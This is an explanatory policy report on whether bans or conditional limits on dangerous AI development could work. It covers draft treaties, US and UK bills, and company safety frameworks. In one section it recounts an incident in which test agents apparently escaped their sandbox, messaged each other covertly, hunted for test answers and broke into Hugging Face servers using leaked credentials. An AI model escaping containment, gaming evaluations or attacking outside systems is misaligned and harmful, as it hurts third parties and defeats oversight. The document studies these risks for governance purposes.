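# Banning the development of AI systems capable of large-scale harm: could states and companies make it hold?

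## What a ban on dangerous AI would forbid

A ban on dangerous AI would forbid anyone from building AI systems able to cause mass harm, whatever the purpose. A shared rule of this kind is called a no-go norm. Proposals differ over what they would forbid. Some would cover systems with a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could enable mass harm, such as substantial help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. Others would cover superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One example is the Statement on Superintelligence, described in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

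Supporters of a ban want governments to outlaw the development of dangerous AI outright. Others would let companies keep building under set conditions and require them to stop only if a model crosses a stated limit. Opponents argue that a ban would fail or do more harm than good.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make one, a developer buys or rents many thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres. In the first stage, called pre-training, these chips adjust the model's internal numbers, or parameters, until the model predicts text and other data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and it is a rough measure of a model's size and cost.

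After the original training run, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. This later training can change a model's abilities considerably. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold during this later training.

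Testers then measure what the model can do, sometimes with its safeguards switched off to find the upper limit of its abilities. Finally, the developer may release the model, either by selling access to it as a service or by publishing its parameters, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can run or alter. Developers keep some models for their own research and never release them.

A ban could apply at any of several stages. Governments could ration chips, cap training compute, forbid some kinds of later training, require a halt when tests reveal a dangerous capability, or forbid release. Nobody can say exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so a rule that applies early would also stop harmless work. Later rules would stop less of that work, but the dangerous system would already exist, and it could leak or its developer could change its mind about holding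 it back.

### The July 2026 incident

An incident in July 2026 showed that AI models can cause harm before they are released. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, was not involved in the test.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident was caused mainly by a research model that the company never meant to release. The model ran as many agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) in closed environments without direct internet access. OpenAI had not applied the full safeguards of its public products because it was testing what the models could do without them. By 8 July agents had found a way onto the internet and a way to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately.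 They began searching outside systems for the answers to the test. On 10 July one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the public internet. Over the next two days agents used these credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

The victim's account is consistent with this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in "over a weekend" (11 and 12 July were a Saturday and a Sunday) and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff connected the alarm to the intrusion on 20 July, and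 OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement the next day.

No person had told the agents to attack anyone. The test contained 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Some agents refused to join in. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled the first security alarm in early July did not recognise the significance. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", quarantined the model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

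This is good evidence that rules which apply only at release miss part of the danger, but weaker evidence that nobody should build such models. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The company also found that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. These results suggest that tighter containment might have been enough, but they come from OpenAI, which has the most reason to present the failure as fixable.

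### Bans on uses, behaviours and development

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes bans on uses of AI from bans on AI behaviours. A ban on a use restricts what people may do with a system. For example, it could forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance of public spaces, even if their system is capable of it. A ban on a behaviour applies to the system's design. It could require a model to refuse every request for help with biological weapons, however the request is worded, and require the developer to prove in advance that it will. Both kinds of limit are called red lines, the term the Global Call for AI Red Lines adopted in September 2025.

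A ban on development forbids making the system at all, however well it might behave and whoever might use it. The US legislators Sanders and Casar propose such a ban in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would forbid any person or entity to "develop or deploy" superintelligent AI. The dispute over banning dangerous AI is about rules of this type.

Three kinds of ban could apply to a model that could help design a dangerous virus. A ban on use would make it an offence to ask the model for the design. A ban on behaviour would require the developer to make the model refuse. Under either ban the model still has the ability, and a thief who copies its parameters may be able to remove the refusals. A ban on development would prevent that theft because the model would not exist, but researchers then couldn't use it to help develop a vaccine.

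In practice, a limit on how AI systems behave can become a ban on developing them. The essay on red lines concedes that developers of today's language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will stay within a given limit, and says they should go back and design them differently. A regulator who required that proof from every developer would in effect ban current frontier models.

### Norms, treaties, laws and company policies

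A ban can also take several legal forms, which differ in whom they bind and in what happens to someone who breaks them.

| Form | Who is bound | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Everyone who accepts it, without legal duty | Criticism, lost standing, perhaps retaliation |
| Treaty | The states that join | Whatever the treaty provides, such as inspections or joint sanctions |
| Law | People and companies within one jurisdiction | Fines, court orders, sometimes prison |
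| Company policy | The company that wrote it | Usually nothing, unless a law or contract backs the policy |

The forms often work together. Treaties such as those on chemical and biological weapons bind governments, which then need national laws to bind their own companies and citizens. Without a treaty, a national law applies only within that country's borders. Norms are usually the first and easiest form to adopt. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. OpenAI's pause after the July incident was voluntary. The company decided what would count as safe enough to resume, and it could change that standard or end the pause whenever it chose.

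### What the law forbids now

No law in force in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom appears to forbid building a general-purpose AI model because of what it can do. Article 5 of the EU AI Act comes closest, but it mostly forbids particular uses of AI.

Article 5 makes it illegal to market, put into service or use AI for certain practices. The list in the EU AI Act's *Prohibited AI Practices* includes:

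- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty;
- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them unjustifiably badly;
- predicting from someone's profile alone that they will commit a crime.

These prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any enforcement action about a year after they took effect.

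Two additions took effect on 2 December 2026, and they come closer to banning systems for what they can do. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider may not market a system that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The prohibition covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any system whose design, training or capabilities make such output foreseeable and repeatable, if the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. But the preamble states that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. The breach is supplying the system without safeguards, or using it to make the forbidden material.

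The rest of the Act has the same limit. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they go on the market or into service, apart from testing in real-world conditions. The Act therefore does not cover a model that is still in training or being tested in a laboratory. But its definition of "putting into service" includes a developer's own use, so the Act may cover a model that a company uses internally, even if nobody outside the company has access.

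American state laws apply earlier in development than European law does, but they forbid less. California's has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require large developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York also require regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, a stage that European law mostly doesn't cover. In both states, a risk counts as catastrophic if it is material and foreseeable, and if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

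New York nearly barred large developers from deploying a frontier model where that would pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law containing that clause in December 2025, but amendments signed in March 2026 removed it before it took effect, Cooley reports. The amended law uses the words "may not develop", but only to forbid developing a frontier model in New York without first filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. A company that has done both may build a model of any capability.

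Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have called for going further. The Sanders-Casar bill had not become law when Reason attacked it in November in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). In September, more than 70 members of both Houses of Parliament asked the British government to support a ban on superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

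### What "feasible" means

People who call a ban feasible or hopeless are often answering different questions. It helps to ask four.

A ban must be defined clearly enough for a developer to know before starting whether a project is legal, and for a court to be able to tell afterwards. Some lines are easier to define than others. The essay on red lines suggests that "autonomous self-replication", an AI system copying itself without permission, involves identifiable actions, whereas "power-seeking" is hard to separate from ordinary competence at a task. Reason objects to the Sanders-Casar bill on similar grounds, arguing that its definition already covers AI in everyday use.

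Compliance is harder for others to check with research models than with products on sale, which everyone can see. A research model kept inside the company leaves no public trace unless the developer reports it or something goes wrong. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions in July and still could not tell which model had carried them out.

A ban needs penalties large enough to matter to whoever breaks it. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and the law covers companies with revenues above $500 million a year, so the fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered. Europe's fine of 7% of turnover is large enough to matter, but only if an authority imposes it. No one can collect a fine from a state that breaks a treaty, so enforcement depends on what other states are willing to do.

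Evidence from September 2026 is mixed on whether those bound by a ban would accept it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In the same week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His objection is partly about verification, since it rests on a prediction of what China would do, and the US government would have less need to guess if it could check whether China had stopped.

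## The case for banning development outright

Supporters of an outright ban agree with Bessent that a country gains little by stopping alone. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues have therefore drafted a treaty for a ban that covers every country. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies how to prevent disasters from advanced AI.

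### The argument

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive most of the dangers of AI, including large cyberattacks and new biological weapons. They treat superintelligence separately because it might become "capable enough to permanently disempower humanity". People usually make a technology safer by learning from accidents, which they could not do if the first serious accident left nobody able to correct it.

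One builder would be enough to cause such an accident. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring them, and the world has survived that partial failure. But Scher and colleagues argue that building a superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", so a ban that almost everyone obeyed could still fail completely. They argue that even good defences might not contain a single rogue system, because some attacks cost far less than the defence against them, and attackers may be ahead for a time even where defenders win in the end. This is plausible for particular weapons, but the claim that one AI system could overpower everyone is much larger, and nobody can test it today.

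Developers also cannot count on tests to reveal dangers. No one can work out from a model's parameters how it will act in situations unlike its training. Current models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users "against the best efforts of their developers", so training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want. These faults are weaker evidence that tests miss dangers, since developers found many of them by testing. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of the test itself, is better evidence of that.

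If all this is right, a rule has to apply before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, governments would have to control everything it is used for, and it might speed up research on its successors. No one knows how much training would produce one, so the limit on training has to be well below the point where danger is likely.

The argument does not require disaster to be probable. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Governments already impose strict rules on risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. The survey figures are opinions that cannot be checked against past cases, but the same lack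 of evidence makes it hard to be confident that the risk is negligible.

### What each group has to assume

Three organisations lead the campaign for a ban, and they do not all need the same premises.

MIRI makes the strongest assumptions. A 2025 book by its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues' proposal for a halt that could last decades depends on a weaker claim, that developers are "not on track to solve the alignment problem" in time. (Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend.) If alignment turned out to be easy, a halt of a few years might be enough, although Scher and colleagues would still want time to deal with misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.

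ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns mainly among legislators, treats superintelligence as a threat to national security. Its draft British law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines the forbidden system by its ability to defeat or get around the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. People can support the bill without believing that AI will develop harmful goals of its own, because an obedient system with those abilities would also be a threat if an enemy controlled it.

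The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, makes the case for a ban that requires the fewest assumptions. People can sign its Statement on Superintelligence if they think that nobody has yet shown superintelligence to be safe and that the public has not agreed to it. This helps to explain why signatories are as different as Prince Harry and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton. But the signatures are limited evidence of support for a halt of several decades or for foreign inspectors in data centres, because someone who expects superintelligence to go well, but wants more evidence first, could sign the statement and still have little reason to accept either measure.

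### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues' draft shows what a ban might involve. Under Article I, each member promises not to build or seek superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. The promise also covers activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), because no one knows how far research can safely go. Members must also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against development in countries that have not joined.

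Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so members would not have to prove a developer's intent.

Article III creates an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China. The council can admit others. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the treaty day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The council also approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspect site at another state's request. The wording of Article III appears to let either country block an inspection of its own sites, although both would continue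 to watch each other with satellites and other intelligence.

**Limits on training.** Article IV sets three levels:

- A developer may do a training run of up to 10^22 operations without telling anyone.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, it must hand over its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It may use only training methods on an approved list.
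- Above 10^24, training is illegal unless the technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

The upper limit is 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 at which California and New York begin to regulate frontier models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would have exceeded it, with about 3 × 10^24 operations in training, as would 50 to 100 models that existed in mid-2025. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download, but any further training would be limited to 10^23 operations.

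**Registering and concentrating chips.** Article V covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country must find all such groups, register them and bring them into declared sites. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Scher and colleagues chose 16 to fit the training limits. That many H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore do a little unapproved training, but an illegal run would be very slow.

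Articles VI and VII extend this control to new chips and to how all chips are used. Inspectors would track chips from the factory, and members would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty. The council could cap yearly production to prevent a country from stockpiling chips and shortening its breakout time, the time it would need to obtain the forbidden system after first breaching the treaty. If inspectors could not tell whether a data centre was obeying the rules, its AI chips would have to be switched off.

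Article VIII restricts work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many unmonitored sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Researchers could do some of this work under supervision. Members would have to ban the rest and prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

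Members would respond to violators first with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then turn to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project. The commentary says that chips gathered in known places would be easier to disable if a member persisted in breaking the treaty. It also compares a single superintelligence built by a country outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. This language leaves room for military force, including against a country that never agreed to the ban.

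The treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest several signs of this: a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single internationally monitored project to develop AI further.

### What the draft's authors concede

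Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist. In mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept it. They suggest starting with exchanges of information and building up to the full treaty in stages. They list the treaty's drawbacks, which include lost benefits from better AI, the loss of America's lead, harm to financial markets and the risk that inspectors learn secrets. They call many of their numbers guesses.

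The technical problems that Scher and colleagues concede matter more, because they get worse with time. They believed the treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could undermine it. The draft mainly controls the training of new models. It leaves existing ones in use because, in August 2025, they did not seem capable of contributing much to the creation of superintelligence. The model that broke into Hugging Face has since been trained, and a treaty signed now that limited only new training would not restrict it or other existing models like it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would have to monitor how people use such models, and that this would be harder and more intrusive than limiting training.

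They also think the treaty might collapse if leaders suspected a secret project somewhere. Those leaders would have to weigh the danger of that project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until development has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met, how governments would enforce the prohibition, or what to do about a country that refused to join.

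The requirement of public support covers more than safety. Even if every expert agreed that superintelligence was safe, people might reject it because of its effect on their jobs or on who holds power. The Future of Life Institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for a ban when it commissioned the poll, and the 64% includes supporters of both temporary and permanent bans. The result suggests that many Americans would accept some prohibition, but it doesn't show how much sacrifice or intrusion they would accept.

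### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and presented it on 23 September. Its main parts are a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI.

The ban covers two kinds of AI system, according to the summary by Sanders and Casar. The first can "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The first definition is much wider because it includes AI that only matches human abilities.

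The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. The agency would monitor frontier models throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forcibly dissolved. The bill would also make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls.

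The sponsors base their case on recent events and the companies' own promises. In the announcement *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders notes that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each said they would pause or stop if their models became too dangerous, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to do so. OpenAI's pause after the July incident is at least a partial exception.

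Some employees of AI companies support the bill. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, quotes a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a Google DeepMind engineer. The engineer, speaking for himself, thought "existential catastrophe" was the most likely result of the current path. The bill has not become law. The report describes it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules, and says that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

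### The British bill and the campaign for a treaty

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's published draft would make it a crime to develop superintelligence deliberately or recklessly, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would have to order the destruction of the models and equipment involved, except any needed as evidence.

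Most of the draft concerns steps that might lead to superintelligence. It names four abilities as warning signs if a model has them without meaningful human direction: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Work designed to make a model materially better at any of these would count as helping to develop superintelligence. Pursuing AI that does AI research largely on its own would also be a crime, again with a maximum sentence of life in prison. The bill would therefore affect what companies do now, long before anyone was close to building a superintelligence.

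Because the draft could not stop development abroad, it would also require the government to seek a worldwide treaty and hold at least two ministerial meetings a year on it. ControlAI has been building support for a treaty in Parliament. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked the group for its help when he opened a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium in January. Stan describes the September letter in which more than 70 members of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue an agreement. Its signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Sobel writes of a larger coalition of over 125 parliamentarians, but they support ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which is a broader demand than a ban.

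The bill is not law either, and has little chance of passing. Its second reading was scheduled for 13 November. Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual members very rarely pass, because Parliament gives them so little time, and this one lacks government support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were, though, "exploring" narrower measures on national security. The government has been slow even on those. Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the companies that make the most powerful models, but had not introduced a law to do so by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026).

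Pressure for measures milder than a ban has continued. On 18 November MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists a "power to stop" among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. A government could use such a power against one dangerous model without banning a whole class.

### Permanent and conditional bans

The four proposals differ in how long a ban would last and in who could end it.

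| Proposal | When the ban ends | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | Not settled; the United States and China control the council |
| Statement on Superintelligence | When there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not stated |
| Sanders and Casar | Never for superintelligence; for other advanced AI, when safety rules are in place | Congress for the ban, the new agency for the pause |
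| ControlAI draft | No end date or condition | Parliament, by repealing the law |

Congress or Parliament can repeal a permanent ban, so in law it differs less from a conditional ban than it seems to. In practice, a company under a conditional ban could keep its staff and chips ready and lobby for an early finding that the conditions had been met. Countries might also prepare to race on the day the ban ended. A permanent ban gives companies less reason to stay ready, but it gives up every benefit that a safe superintelligence might bring, and it loses the support of people who want to build one eventually.

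The argument about irreversible accidents and unreliable tests supports only a conditional ban, because it would no longer apply if scientists learned to build superintelligence safely. A permanent ban needs another reason, and ControlAI's concern about national security could provide one. However much alignment improved, a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still let its owner overpower a government.

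### Scientific freedom

A treaty that forbids teaching or publishing parts of computer science would restrict scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues accept this, and call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They defend theirs on the grounds that better training methods have cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24, the treaty's upper limit, in a little over four years. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers. Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of seven.

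This is a good reply if the trend continues. A government that banned superintelligence but left research free would have to keep lowering the limit, or the ban would fail. However, progress might slow even without a research ban, because researchers could no longer test their ideas in large training runs.

Scher and colleagues also point to precedents. Since 1946 American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA. But the biologists chose their own limits, and American courts have never settled whether the nuclear secrecy rule violates freedom of speech. Knowledge of AI is also already spread across many private companies, which the draft's commentary describes as a challenge. Scher and colleagues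 themselves say that precedents show governments can adopt such measures but don't show that the measures will work.

The draft protects research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general abilities. But a body answerable to Washington and Beijing would still decide which questions many computer scientists could study. People who think the risk of extinction is near 10% may accept that control, but the objection is much stronger for anyone who thinks the risk is tiny.

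### Deciding when AI is safe

A conditional ban also needs someone to decide when its conditions have been met. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for "broad scientific consensus", but Rough notes that experts still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible. A few determined sceptics might keep the ban in place for ever, or a government that wanted to end it might choose a panel likely to say the conditions had been met.

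Scher and colleagues' conditions are more concrete, but they conflict with part of the case for a ban, which is that nobody can tell how an AI system will act in situations unlike its training. A far more capable system would face many such situations. Under the treaty, alignment researchers would work mostly with models no more powerful than today's, so years of success with those models would be limited evidence that a superintelligence was safe. The monitored international project they propose would partly address this, since it could build stronger systems slowly and study each one, but every step would still carry some risk.

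Supporters of a ban can answer that this uncertainty is a reason to have one. If nobody could recognise proof of safety, no company can claim to have it now. That is a strong reply to a company that wants to go ahead today, but it does not help a government decide when to lift the ban. Nuclear power regulators face a similar problem and handle it by deciding how much risk to accept. Scher and colleagues say that a 10% chance of extinction is too high, but not what chance would be low enough.

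## The case for conditional limits, and how companies have kept theirs

Leading AI companies and many scientists prefer conditional limits to a ban. Under these limits, a developer has to stop or meet set conditions only when a model reaches a specified threshold. Developers can examine each model as they build it, so nobody has to decide in advance how much training is too much.

The main advantage of conditional limits is that harmless work can continue. Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, wrote that more capable models would probably also bring greater benefits, perhaps including ways to prevent catastrophes. Its goal was therefore to make them safe to use rather than prohibit them.

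Conditional limits can also attract people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help terrorists make a biological weapon gives up little by promising to stop if it does. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for developers to halt together when tests reveal a danger, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The experts may have had very different ideas of what counts as sufficiently dangerous.

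The disadvantage of a conditional limit is that a dangerous model may already exist when the limit applies. The developer must notice the danger in time and be willing to stop when stopping is expensive.

### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise that names a dangerous capability, a way to test for it, and the safeguards a developer needs if a model has it. The developer also promises to halt if those safeguards are not ready. A company's frontier safety framework is its published set of these commitments.

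OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how this works. It covers three areas, with two thresholds in each.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack |
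| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a good engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if the model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against ..." when given only a general goal. It tests models for such abilities during development and before release, although tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

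OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before a High model is deployed and while a Critical model is still in development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for a Critical model, so the framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has.

An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. Nobody outside the company can order a halt under this framework.

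### Appeals for shared limits

A company's thresholds bind only that company, so scientists, campaigners and governments have asked for shared ones. Over time these appeals have gained more powerful supporters but become less specific.

The most definite is an early one. Scientists from China and the West met in Beijing in March 2024 for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five limits. No AI system should:

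- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The scientists wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and developers to prove that their systems would stay within the limits. A country would have access to world markets only if its rules passed an international audit. The statement does not define how much help with a weapon is "substantial" or specify who would carry out the audit.

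Developers may already have crossed the line on cyberattacks, which bans the ability as well as its use. OpenAI has rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in summer 2026, as High in cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, this means the model can automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of serious software flaws.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recounts that 20 technology organisations signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, while 27 countries and the European Union undertook to identify risk thresholds for frontier AI. Each company promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. The promise is strong because it covers development as well as release.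 But each company chooses its own threshold, and the commitments contain no penalty for choosing a lax one or ignoring it.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, asks governments to replace such promises by the end of 2026 with an international agreement that has "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai has also signed. The organisers give examples of possible red lines, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but they endorse none of them and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats.

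Governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement by early December 2026, and with less than four weeks left, they will almost certainly miss the deadline. World leaders made a joint appeal on AI in September, but they asked for much less.

The President of Finland's appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also ask members of the United Nations to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". They do not name a threshold or say what states should do after they convene. Neither the United States nor China has signed.

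### Pacing the frontier

In June 2026 Anthropic argued in a post that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of advanced AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. The company's main worry was AI that could design its own successor. It wanted a system that would let laboratories check that their rivals had stopped, so that nobody could use a slowdown to get ahead in secret. OpenAI had published a different view the day before, arguing that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace.

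The two companies had moved closer by the end of July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing frontier AI development by agreement, without necessarily stopping it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

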